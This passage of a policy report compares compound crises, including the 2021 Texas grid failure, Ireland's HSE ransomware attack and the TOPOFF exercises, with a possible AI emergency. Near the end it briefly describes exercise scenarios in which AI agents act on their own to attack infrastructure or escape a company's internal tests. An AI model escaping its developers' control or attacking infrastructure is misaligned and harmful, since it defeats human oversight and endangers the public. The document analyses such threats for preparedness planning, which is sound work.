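Grid planners elsewhere had made a related mistake in their formal calculations. The usual American standard allows a shortage of generating capacity on no more than one day in ten years. To work out how much spare capacity that requires, planners reduce each generator's history of breakdowns to a single probability, then combine the probabilities as if breakdowns were independent.

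Suppose a grid has 100 equal plants, each out of action on 5 per cent of days. If they fail independently, 15 or more will be out together on about one day in 7,400. Now suppose that one day in 100 is bitterly cold, and that each plant has a 30 per cent chance of failing on those days and slightly under 5 per cent on other days, so the average remains 5 per cent. Fifteen or more plants will then be out together on about one day in 100. A planner who looks only at the average failure rate would miss this difference.

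In *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (2018), Murphy, Apt and colleagues tested the assumption that generating units fail independently. They used more than two million reports of outages and other events from 2012 to 2015 to reconstruct the hourly history of about 8,000 units. Units tended to fail together in most regions of the United States and Canada, and in every season. The pattern remained when the researchers removed Hurricane Sandy and the severe cold of January 2014 from the data. In one region, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic states to the Great Lakes, 22.6 per cent of capacity was out in the worst hour, four times the average.

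Clustering alone does not show why generators fail together. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) examines weather as a cause, using 23 years of records from 1,845 generators in the largest US electricity market, which covers parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In the model, a generator is either working normally or at least partly out of action, and its chance of changing state in any hour depends on the temperature and total demand. At a given temperature and demand, the model treats each generator's failures as independent of the others', so failures cluster because the generators share the same weather. Cold affected gas and diesel plants most, and heat affected nuclear plants most. The model predicted outages significantly better than the standard method did. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon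 University, where the work was done, assuming independence can lead planners to buy too little capacity.

This model can represent the first part of the Texas failure, in which cold stopped many plants at once, but not the second, in which one failure caused the next. Power cuts stopped gas wells, and the loss of gas then stopped power plants. Planners would need to map those connections separately, and in 2021 neither ERCOT nor most utilities had a full list of critical gas sites.

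### The Texas grid since 2021

After the blackout, ERCOT's assessments gradually began to combine risks. Its first winter forecast afterward assumed extreme demand of 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW below the February 2021 peak (S&P Global, 2021), but it included cases in which high outages and low renewable output together could force power cuts. A year later, ERCOT estimated that high demand, plant breakdowns and weak wind combined could leave it at least 9,000 MW short, according to MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable*.

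Texas also changed the grid itself. Power plants and transmission sites must now protect their equipment against extreme weather, and ERCOT inspects them. *Weatherization Overview* (Kezell, 2026) reports 509 inspections in the winter of 2025–26. ERCOT gave owners time to fix faults in 75 cases in the winter of 2022–23 and in none in 2025–26. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists other measures, including more reserve power, earlier orders for plants to start up, and fuel stored on site at some gas plants in case the pipelines run short. The stored fuel makes the electricity supply less dependent on pipelines, but plants under that scheme generated only about 340 MW in January 2026, a small part of the supply.

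At a board meeting in February 2026, ERCOT's chief executive compared the winter storms since 2021. *CEO Update* (Vegas, 2026) gives each storm a severity score and the share of capacity, excluding renewables and batteries, that was out of service at the worst moment.

| Storm | Severity score | Capacity out, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,887 | 33.1 |
| February 2022 | 324 | 12.6 |
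| December 2022 | 763 | 18.6 |
| January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5 |
| January 2025 | 209 | 9.9 |
| February 2025 | 186 | 7.7 |
| January 2026 | 387 | 7.1 |

The fall from 33 per cent to 7 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because no later storm scored even half as high as 2021's. Comparing similar storms is fairer. The January 2026 storm was slightly more severe than the one in February 2022 but knocked out little more than half as large a share. The January 2024 storm was worse than the one in December 2022 but also did less damage. These are ERCOT's own scores, but outside bodies report improvement too. NERC found that operators did not have to order cuts during the Arctic storms of January 2025, although unplanned outages across the eastern and Texas grids peaked at 71,022 MW. MRO's *Generation outages during extreme cold weather*, from the reliability body for the north-central states,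 credits better preparation for operators getting through the January storms of 2024, 2025 and 2026 without cutting off customers.

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, seriously tested the Texas grid's ability to meet demand. Demand peaked at 75,572 MW, and ERCOT (2026) estimates that it would have reached 84,558 MW if customers had not reduced their use, well above the estimate for February 2021. ERCOT issued no emergency alert and did not ask the public to save power. Batteries, of which Texas had hardly any in 2021, briefly supplied more than 7,000 MW, or 9.5 per cent of the total, according to KRGV's *Texas power grid weathered another winter storm*. Cloud over parts of the state also kept temperatures higher than forecast, and many schools and businesses had closed.

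Fern caused widespread generator failures and strained gas deliveries in the eastern United States, so the old weakness remains elsewhere. In Texas, it is harder to say how long a freeze the grid could survive, because batteries run down in hours and the 2021 shortage lasted for days. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, reported that ERCOT attributes part of this growth to data centres. In December 2026 Trapnell, in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter*, wrote that ERCOT considered an emergency more likely that winter than the winter before because of growing demand. Most of the experts in the article still thought the grid was much stronger than in 2021.

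### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cold in Texas raised the demand for electricity and reduced the supply at the same time. ERCOT's worst-case scenario combined the two, but it assumed extremes that were too mild and left out low wind. A widely used AI model could have a similar effect on security teams. If it made fraud and intrusion easier, the teams would have more incidents to handle, and some of the attacks would hit their own employers. Analysts who estimated each kind of attack separately, and assumed that all responders were available, would account for combined effects even less than ERCOT did.

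The gas wells suggest a second parallel. When ERCOT took the only step that could save the grid, it unknowingly damaged its own fuel supply. An agency that ordered a compromised AI service to shut down could also cause unintended damage if it had no record of which hospitals or utilities relied on the service. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, already groups cyberattacks with extreme weather and fuel shortages as events that can disable many generators at once.

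But Murphy and colleagues could measure how strongly cold links failures because they had decades of hourly records and temperature readings. Nobody has comparable records for AI-enabled harms. The link between AI-enabled harms may also be weaker, since cold acts on every exposed pipe, while a new AI model does harm only if people decide to misuse it or systems go wrong.

In other ways, the comparison understates the danger of AI-enabled attacks. ERCOT had a week's notice in 2021, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can wait until reserves are lowest. ERCOT's public dashboards show the state of its reserves, which helps Texans prepare but would also show an attacker when a small disruption might do the most harm. Insulation works equally well against every freeze of the same severity, but a human attacker who finds one way in closed can look for another.

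## A cyberattack during a pandemic: Ireland's health service in 2021

In May 2021 Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) faced two crises with separate causes, unlike Texas, where the cold alone damaged several systems. The HSE, which runs Ireland's public health services, was more than a year into its response to Covid-19 when criminals locked its computers with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consulting firm. Conti is the name of both the ransomware and the Russia-based gang behind it. PwC thought this attack was probably the first use of ransomware to hit an entire national health service.

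### Eight weeks of missed warnings

On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened an Excel file attached to an email that had arrived two days earlier. The file infected the computer, whose antivirus software had not updated its list of known threats for more than a year. The software did detect two hacking tools that ransomware gangs often use on 31 March, but the HSE had set it to report threats without blocking them. Investigators found no significant activity for the next five weeks. On 7 May the attackers reached the HSE's servers, and over the following five days they broke into seven hospitals. The hospitals and the HSE shared a national network with few internal barriers, which helped staff reach the programs they needed but also made it easy for an intruder to move around.

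Several people noticed something wrong. On 10 May one hospital asked its security contractor about alerts on its systems. The contractor said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to isolate the malicious files. On 12 May another hospital reset 4,500 passwords and asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. The addresses belonged to the HSE's own servers, yet HSE staff concluded that the trouble was coming from the hospital. PwC does not name the hospitals, but *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies the second as Beaumont Hospital. On 13 May the HSE's security supplier reported unresolved threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The Department of Health received a similar warning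 that day and called in specialists and the National Cyber Security Centre, who blocked the ransomware on nearly all of its systems.

The HSE had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, two of them students, to protect more than 70,000 devices. According to PwC, the staff missed the warnings because they lacked expertise and a good way to sort serious alerts from minor ones. These weaknesses had existed for years, so the HSE would probably have missed the warnings even without a pandemic.

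The attackers do not seem to have timed the attack to exploit Covid-19 either. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* cites warnings from the FBI and other agencies that widespread ransomware attacks on health care coincided with the pandemic. *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19* describes an attack in early 2020 on Brno University Hospital, one of the main Covid testing centres in the Czech Republic, which had to shut down all its computers and postpone operations. But the pandemic lasted so long that any attack in 2020 or 2021 would have overlapped with it, so the overlap is weak evidence of opportunism. The Irish employee had already received four similar emails between December 2020 and February 2021, which looks like routine persistence by criminals who would have attacked in any year.

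### A health service on paper

The attackers set off the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failures before 3 a.m., and shortly after 5 a.m. the HSE decided to disconnect the whole national network. By 10 a.m. it had started switching off all its systems. HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80 per cent of the IT environment. Forensic investigators found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, which was probably an undercount. Staff lost every IT system the HSE provided, because the shutdown also removed those the ransomware had missed.

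The shutdown ended the attackers' access. But the HSE had no map of which clinical services depended on which systems, much as Texas utilities had no full list of critical gas sites. People at some hospitals told PwC that the decision had not accounted for the risks of disconnecting so abruptly.

Email and networked phones failed along with the other systems. The HSE texted its work phones at about 2 p.m., but staff without one did not get the message, and some staff first heard of the attack on the news. Six people handled internal communications for a workforce of 130,000.

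On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, though emergency care continued. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Staff carried handwritten forms to laboratories and brought the results back the same way. One hospital could not tell who had an appointment unless patients brought their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask about a patient who was due for an operation but had already had it.

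Community clinics relied less on computers than hospitals did, and PwC judged that the services still keeping paper records were arguably the best equipped for a long outage. Four maternity hospitals with electronic records had planned only for short interruptions and lost access to patients' histories. Some staff had never worked on paper. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases worldwide, found that junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems had the same difficulty. Staff also had to type the paper records back in later and correct the duplicates and gaps.

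### Which Covid services kept going

Vaccination continued almost without a break, because the HSE took the online vaccination system down for only a few hours. The system ran in the cloud and the ransomware did not encrypt it. According to PwC, the attack could have been far worse if it had encrypted cloud systems like this one. As a workaround, Covid testing centres issued appointments through Healthmail, a secure email service. The ambulance service was unaffected. The HSE could still publish updates for staff on its public website, which it had made less dependent on its own infrastructure after earlier IT failures.

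The HSE temporarily lost its Covid reporting system. It was not due to resume reports on the epidemic from its national infectious disease database until 2 September, more than three months after the attack. It could continue vaccinating and testing, but with less information about where the virus was spreading.

Separate systems and improvisation did more than emergency plans to keep some services running. The HSE had plans for storms, pandemics, accidents and terrorist attacks, all of which bring a surge of patients, but in each plan it had assumed that its own systems would be working.

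### Tired staff and outside help

The pandemic made the HSE both better and worse at handling the attack. Its national crisis team met at 8:30 a.m. on the first day, less than four hours after the HSE formally declared a critical IT incident, in part because Covid-19 had made such meetings routine. But the doctors, nurses and administrators who had to work without computers had already been through four waves of the virus. Some had just come back from Covid duties and were tired before the attack began. Within days managers saw a risk of burnout among those running the response, so they introduced rotas and brought occupational health staff into the crisis room to check on people.

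The IT specialists were a separate and much smaller group, so extra nurses could not have relieved them. About 350 people ran the HSE's systems, and PwC found that recovery depended heavily on a few individuals, which helped to prolong it. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that the national radiotherapy team was already used to working together, which helped it adapt quickly. Restarting treatment still took several days, and staff worked such long hours that they had no normal family life for the first two weeks.

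*A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) credits the rapid and inventive response of frontline staff with keeping services going. Some of the researchers work for the HSE, but PwC reached much the same view. Neither account measures how much harm patients suffered. PwC found little data on this, partly because of the backlog of paper records and partly because the effects of the attack were hard to separate from those of Covid-19 and existing staff shortages.

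On the first day the HSE called in the police cybercrime bureau, Interpol and the National Cyber Security Centre, and by 10:30 a.m. it had engaged a specialist response firm. Other suppliers also helped, some without charge. The HSE had no standing contracts setting out what each would do, so its staff spent a lot of time explaining the health service to newcomers, and some teams collected the same information twice. After about five days the HSE recognised that nobody was coordinating the work and asked the Defence Forces for help. Soldiers set up a situation centre with shared records and a regular schedule of meetings. Participants told PwC that this let them concentrate on repairs.

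The most valuable help was a key to unlock the files, which the attackers posted on 20 May even though the Irish government had refused to pay. The response firm tested the key and built a more reliable version. The HSE then stopped trying to restore systems from its backups, which dated from different times and had not been fully tested. Moore and colleagues record that radiology, diagnostics, maternity and cancer services had priority. The HSE had unlocked 47 per cent of its servers after one month, 94 per cent after two and all of them after three. By 21 September it had restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications.

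The four-month recovery is therefore a poor guide to how long a similar attack would disrupt services without a decryption key. PwC could not say with confidence that every service would have recovered in good time, or at all, without the key.

### The hospitals next door in San Diego

A study from California gives a better measure of how an attack on one health provider affects others. On 1 May 2021, two weeks before the Irish attack, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The group worked on paper and sent ambulances elsewhere, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, compared 19,857 emergency visits to two nearby hospitals, whose computers were working normally, across three four-week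 periods before, during and after the attack.

| Two unaffected hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median stay of patients later admitted, hours | 10.2 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
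| Suspected stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Daily visits rose by 15 per cent and ambulance arrivals by 35 per cent, with ambulances bringing about two-thirds of the extra patients. The pressure also spread beyond the two hospitals. An emergency department that is too full can ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which is called diversion. The county's hospitals spent a combined median of 27 hours a day on diversion before the attack and 47 during it. Each hospital that turned ambulances away sent more patients to the others, which shows the weakness of mutual aid on a small scale.

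The two hospitals protected their most urgent patients, but others waited longer or gave up waiting. The number of confirmed strokes more than doubled, yet the median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack, and clot-dissolving treatment started no later. These times are measured from arrival at the hospital, so they would not include any time stroke patients lost on a longer ambulance journey.

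The study has no control group, so some of the increase may have had other causes, such as the season or infectious disease. Daily visits stayed well above their earlier level even when the attacked hospitals were working again, which suggests that other causes did play a part, though ambulance arrivals fell back most of the way. Compared with the average of the periods before and after the attack, visits rose by about 10 per cent during it and ambulance arrivals by about 29 per cent. Stroke numbers were small, and the researchers had no data from the county's other two large hospital groups, which treated 37 per cent of inpatients. They also warn that the attacked hospitals were unusually concentrated in one area, which may have magnified the effect on their neighbours.

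The study did not look at deaths. The only earlier research on patient outcomes that Dameff and colleagues knew of covered the 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected more than 80 British hospitals. That research found no difference in mortality, but responders halted WannaCry within a day, so the result is weak evidence about a four-week outage.

In San Diego, patients could go to hospitals that the attack had not affected. Ireland's public hospitals all depended to some degree on the HSE's network, so the attack disrupted many that would normally have taken one another's patients. Some hospitals used private clinics for the scans that cancer patients needed before they could resume radiotherapy.

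### Costa Rica's national emergency

In 2022 Conti attacked the government of Costa Rica. The attacks began on the night of 17 April and eventually affected nearly 30 public bodies, including the finance and labour ministries, the weather service, a state internet provider and a municipal electricity company. The finance ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, which delayed imports and exports. The government refused to pay the ransom. On 8 May, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency.

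The victims also included Costa Rica's science and technology ministry, which houses the national team for responding to cyberattacks. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, was able to help the HSE from the first day. Costa Rica sought help from abroad and received it from the United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft.

On 31 May, with the emergency still in force, another ransomware group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs Costa Rica's public hospitals and clinics. The fund switched off its digital patient records, and staff went back to paper while Covid-19 was still circulating. The foreign help had not prevented a second attack six weeks after the first, since a response team can repair one ministry while dozens of other public bodies remain exposed.

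Costa Rica's helpers could come because they had no comparable emergency at home. Ireland found help within hours even though May 2021 was a busy month for attacks on health care. Besides the attack in San Diego, ransomware hit the Waikato health board in New Zealand, and the FBI reported that it had identified at least 16 Conti attacks on American health care and emergency services. Those victims were far apart, and most were much smaller than a national health service. Neither Ireland nor Costa Rica had to compete for specialists with several other governments in the same week, which would strain the supply of cyber responders much more.

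## Exercises that rehearse several attacks or an AI emergency

Officials can rehearse a crisis in which several places need the same help at once, which Ireland and Costa Rica never faced. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. In a full-scale exercise, crews, hospitals and laboratories also carry out some of those decisions. In May 2000, the US government ran a full-scale exercise that simulated plague in Denver, mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and radioactive bombs in and around Washington, all within a few days.

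### Three attacks in one weekend

Congress ordered the TOPOFF exercise, named for the "top officials" it involved. FEMA and the Department of Justice ran it, and it was the largest peacetime terrorism exercise either had sponsored up to then. The main official account is *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001), by the National Response Team, a group of 16 federal agencies that deal with spills of oil and dangerous chemicals.

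In the script, terrorists secretly released plague bacteria in Denver on Wednesday 17 May. Pneumonic plague, the form that spreads through the air, takes two or three days to cause symptoms, so the exercise began on Saturday, when sick people started to fill the city's hospitals. A van then exploded on the Portsmouth docks and released mustard gas. Shortly after noon a bomb scattered radioactive material at a Washington hospital, causing more than 20 casualties. A second one caused more than 100 at a Maryland arena the next morning. On Monday the authorities raided the place where the terrorists had built the bombs.

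The organisers had designed the Washington bombs as the third part of TOPOFF, to see how the country would handle a radiological attack while already responding to two other disasters. Late in the planning, senior officials split them off into a separate, simultaneous exercise. The National Response Team thought this made the whole exercise less effective. State and local crews around Washington played for only part of a day. Exercise staff also gave field teams readings showing far less contamination than the computer models had, perhaps because the organisers worried about public perception. With so little to clean up, the Washington attack made few demands on the agencies that were busy in Denver and Portsmouth.

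The Energy Department, which has specialist teams for radiological accidents, also cut back its part in the Washington exercise because a real incident needed its resources. The National Response Team doesn't name the incident, but it may have been the forest fire threatening Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The department had sent a radiological team there on 11 May, according to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's *WIPP Radiological Assistance Team Dispatched To Los Alamos as Precautionary Measure* (2000). The cutback was unscripted and left the exercise short of the experts it was supposed to test.

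### Denver runs out of room

Colorado's health department had more warning of the exercise than it would have of a real attack. The organisers had told it the probable weekend and the possible diseases, so it prepared for about eight weeks, according to *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000), an account from inside the department. It picked 25 of its 1,050 employees for response teams. Hoffman and Norton concluded that a real attack of this size would occupy every employee and stop all routine work.

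By the end of the first day, 16 hospitals, 13 of which existed only on paper, had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths. After three days the totals were 3,700 cases and 950 deaths. At least 780 of these patients had caught the disease from someone else rather than from the original release. Doctors normally isolate plague patients and trace their close contacts. The Denver hospitals had too few staff and empty rooms to isolate patients, partly because healthy but worried people were also coming in, and the health department had too few trained interviewers to trace contacts.

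Officials also found it harder to follow the outbreak as it grew. Denver's hospitals usually relied on their infection-control staff to report cases, but during the exercise those staff had many other duties and reported late. Hoffman and Norton recommend sending a public health team to each hospital to count cases, which would take more staff from a department already short of them.

Because isolation was impossible, Colorado ordered everyone in metropolitan Denver, about two million people, to stay at home. Hoffman and Norton doubt that such an order would have worked. Households need fresh food within days, and the authorities have to identify essential workers, protect them and let them travel. The National Response Team, by contrast, complained that officials had presented most of the restrictions as voluntary, and wanted the state to enforce a strict quarantine at once. The exercise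 could not settle this disagreement, because no residents of Denver had to decide whether to obey.

The health department lost a lot of time to conference calls. Hoffman and Norton report that lines of authority were clear, but so many people joined each call that decisions became slow. The department would have preferred to meet in one place, but each agency was most comfortable in its own command centre. *A Plague on Your City* (Henderson, Inglesby and colleagues, 2001) also identifies problems with leadership and decision-making, as well as with sharing out scarce supplies and containing a disease.

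Hoffman and Norton's most important lesson is about balancing treatment and prevention. The hospitals pressed hard for reinforcements, and the department put great effort into finding them. By the third day, it was clear that the number of patients would not fall unless controlling the spread got as much effort as treating the sick.

### Who was in charge in Portsmouth

Portsmouth had only 25,000 residents and could not have handled a chemical attack alone. It drew on more than 40 sources of mutual aid in New Hampshire, Maine and Massachusetts, according to American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism*. Local organisers had called these towns beforehand to warn that they might have to send a fire engine or an ambulance on an unknown date. The exercise therefore tested whether the neighbours could work together, but not whether they would be free to come.

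Federal coordinators arrived within an hour, but the responders never agreed on a single command. They worked from three places: the scene, a command post four and a half miles (7 km) away, and an operations centre for the federal agencies. The local fire chief was reluctant to leave the scene and give up tactical decisions. Agencies had trouble reaching one another, though the information they did exchange was accurate. Two other press offices operated alongside FEMA's.

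The longest delay came from a change in who was in charge. The Coast Guard asked the Defense Department for a Marine Corps unit that specialises in chemical and biological attacks. Before the unit set out, the president declared an emergency in the scenario. Such a declaration is meant to bring in more federal help, but it also put FEMA in charge of dealing with the consequences. The Defense Department then refused the Coast Guard's request because it should have come through FEMA, and the unit left almost 24 hours late.

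A single attack would have been enough to expose any of these problems in Denver or Portsmouth. The two cities also competed for responders less than one might expect, because Denver needed nurses, ventilators and antibiotics while Portsmouth needed people who could handle chemicals. The National Response Team notes that its own system for chemical spills played a much smaller part in Denver. Attacks of different kinds may therefore strain separate groups of responders on the ground and still overload the offices that coordinate them. At the Environmental Protection Agency's headquarters, one person had to coordinate the regional offices and was overwhelmed. Already being in an emergency did help the agency in one respect, because the liaison it had sent to the FBI's operations centre for the first two attacks passed on the news of the Washington bomb.

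Two later rounds of TOPOFF gave clearer evidence of competition for responders. The 2003 exercise simulated a radiological bomb in Seattle and plague in Chicago. The 2005 exercise combined plague in New Jersey with mustard gas and an explosion in Connecticut, while Britain and Canada ran linked exercises. The government had one Domestic Emergency Support Team, a group of experts who fly to the site of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack to help the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) reports that participants in both rounds found they needed a second team for simultaneous attacks. An exercise with a single attack would have missed this shortage, because one team would have been enough.

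### One pandemic and one power grid

Most exercises since then have rehearsed one kind of emergency at a time. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, in which a new strain of influenza spread from China to the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states and many hospitals, local health departments and companies. In the scenario 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

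The *New York Times* made the department's draft after-action report, dated October 2019, public in March 2020. Officials had not been sure whether the health department or FEMA was leading the response, or where the money for it would come from. States did not know how to request supplies, and they disagreed about when to close schools. The country could not make enough masks and other protective equipment, and much of the supply came from abroad.

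Much of this soon happened for real. The health department led the federal response to Covid-19 until March 2020, when FEMA took over its operations. States competed with one another and with the federal government for masks and ventilators. The planners had chosen a different virus but correctly identified weak points in the institutions that would have to respond. Crimson Contagion contained no second emergency, so it did not test what hospitals would do if they lost their computers during a pandemic, as Ireland's did in 2021.

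GridEx rehearses more than one kind of attack, but on a single industry. NERC, the grid reliability body, has run it every two years since 2011. Utilities practise responding to cyberattacks on control systems combined with physical attacks, such as gunfire at substations, and senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop discussion. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part in November 2023. Participants have repeatedly discussed the industry's dependence on others, especially gas suppliers and phone companies. Repair crews need the phone networks, which themselves need power.

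GridEx comes closer than Crimson Contagion to a compound crisis because it includes cyber and physical attacks, which require different specialists at the same utility. But each utility adapts the scenario to its own needs, so it can choose how difficult to make the exercise. The hospitals, banks and police forces that would want help from the same outside cyber experts mostly do not take part.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

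The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 AI specialists from government and industry met for about four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to talk through an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, dealt with an incident in the financial sector. The main public result was a January 2025 guide to how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Each exercise covered a single incident and most participants worked in cybersecurity, so neither tested how an AI failure would strain hospitals or emergency managers.

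RAND, a research institute, runs "Day After" exercises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Current and former officials and outside experts play the president's senior security advisers. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, they face a wave of cyberattacks on American infrastructure without knowing whether a foreign state, terrorists or AI agents acting on their own are responsible. The players found it very hard to choose a response without this information, because a threat of retaliation may deter a government but not a runaway program, and shutting down data centres would be a poor response to an ordinary state attack. The scenario has several targets but only one culprit, and if two unrelated attackers struck together, the players would also have to find out that there were two.

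In October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone finding an unexpected way to misuse a public model. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

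The attack in this scenario could disrupt several services at once, but the executives rehearsed the political reaction rather than the repairs. They assumed that Democrats would come out of the November midterm elections stronger and would move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles: Congress might lack the expertise, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and people could already download many capable models. According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

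An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company prepares by running exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company published findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises also covered technical matters, such as who would shut down a model that hospitals relied on. Plans for such emergencies exist, but reviewing a plan does not test the same things as rehearsing it.

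### Lawson's objection

Sean Lawson, who studies how Americans talk about cyber threats, replied to the Axios story within a week. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that the companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity debates have followed for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless a story frightens it into acting first. Reporters then treat the worries of important people as evidence of the danger.

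Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned it into a planning method in the 1990s. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Many later exercises and films also depicted a digital catastrophe. When Lawson wrote, the United States was at war with Iran, and he judged that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses.

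Lawson does not dismiss planning, and he notes that political scientists have been making wargames more rigorous. He objects to the purpose the stories serve, arguing that a company that rehearses a disaster and tells legislators about it is also promoting itself, just as its research on threats can serve as marketing. Curi's reporting fits this reading in one important respect, since the executives' main activity was lobbying. But Lawson had not seen the exercises and, like everyone else outside the companies, relied on her account.

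The history he cites is better evidence that the scenarios were poor forecasts than that cyberattacks are not dangerous. Some of the harm did occur, though seldom as the scenarios described. The gangs that attacked Ireland and Costa Rica wanted money, and they disrupted services without causing a collapse. The AI case that Curi describes is similar. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it.

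Crimson Contagion offers the best reply to Lawson, because the failures it exposed turned up in a real pandemic within months. It also suggests which results of an exercise to trust. The 586,000 deaths and the casualties in Denver were scripted, and the organisers could have picked any number. It therefore hardly matters that *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, gives 2,000 deaths by the end of the Denver exercise, while Hoffman and Norton counted 950 on the third day. But no organiser told the Defense Department to turn down the Coast Guard, or the officials in Crimson Contagion to disagree about who was in charge. Participants made those choices while doing something close to their real jobs, and they would probably act similarly in a real emergency.

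Participants' behaviour is less informative when the script is unrealistic. In the Denver scenario some hospitals received up to ten times their normal number of patients, whereas in San Diego in 2021 a rise of 15 per cent lengthened waits at the hospitals next to the attacked ones. Any city's hospitals would fail at ten times their normal load, so the exercise could not show at what load Denver's hospitals would begin to fail. Organisers can also make the response too easy. In the 2005 exercise federal teams deployed sooner than they could have in reality, and the federal government sent New Jersey a mobile hospital with 10,000 beds that the state had not asked for and was not ready to use.

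The sponsors' interests can also shape a script, as Lawson suspects. The law required states to exhaust their own resources before the military could step in, and state planners told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the attacks simulated in the 2005 exercise would not have exhausted them. They said the situation was artificial, created so that the military could take part. Such an exercise can still teach soldiers and state officials how to work together, but it is not evidence that the states would need the military.

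The reply to Lawson works for exercises that test responders and report how they did. It is weaker for the companies' scenarios, at least as Curi describes them, because the parts that have become public are predictions about an attack and about Congress. RAND's exercises fall in between. Nobody can check an invented attack by AI agents against experience, but the exercises also showed that players had difficulty choosing a response before they knew who the attacker was, and officials could run the same exercise with different players to see whether that recurs.

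### Why the same findings come back

After TOPOFF 3, participants said that exercises kept revealing the same problems. In the 2000 exercise, Portsmouth struggled with three command centres. In the 2003 exercise, three counties, a city, a state, the FBI and FEMA each opened their own, which a National Response Team review found slowed decisions considerably. Other recurring problems were a shortage of expert teams and confusion over what each agency should do when the national terrorism alert reached its highest level.

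The most instructive problem to recur in these exercises is funding. In the 2003 exercise, Illinois asked for federal aid after a simulated plague attack, but the epidemic did not count as a major disaster because the disaster aid law did not mention biological events, and FEMA took that to exclude them. The health department could declare a public health emergency, but it then had to pay for the response itself, and fewer federal resources were available. Two years later, neither the law nor FEMA's reading of it had changed. Players in the Crimson Contagion exercise were still unsure about funding in 2019. In March 2020 President Trump declared Covid-19 a major disaster in New York, and declarations for every other state followed, which showed that the government could solve at least part of the problem quickly once a real epidemic forced it to.

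The office that ran the exercises could not have solved the problem, because it had the authority to plan and run the next TOPOFF but not to change a statute or pay for a second expert team. When the DHS Office of Inspector General made its recommendations, the office tried to pass four of them to other parts of the department and a fifth to Congress or the government's auditors and budget office. The inspectors agreed that the office could not solve some policy problems, but asked it at least to set up a system to record every problem found in an exercise and track it until someone fixed it. The office did not respond to that recommendation.

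Organisers also have little reason to dwell on repeated failures. The inspectors judged that the 2005 exercise broadly met its objectives, which included involving top officials and coordinating public information. An exercise can meet objectives like these and leave responders no better prepared. It can also displace other exercises. Connecticut spent about $1 million of its federal exercise money on TOPOFF 3 instead of on its own exercises, and its staff put in about 15,000 hours.

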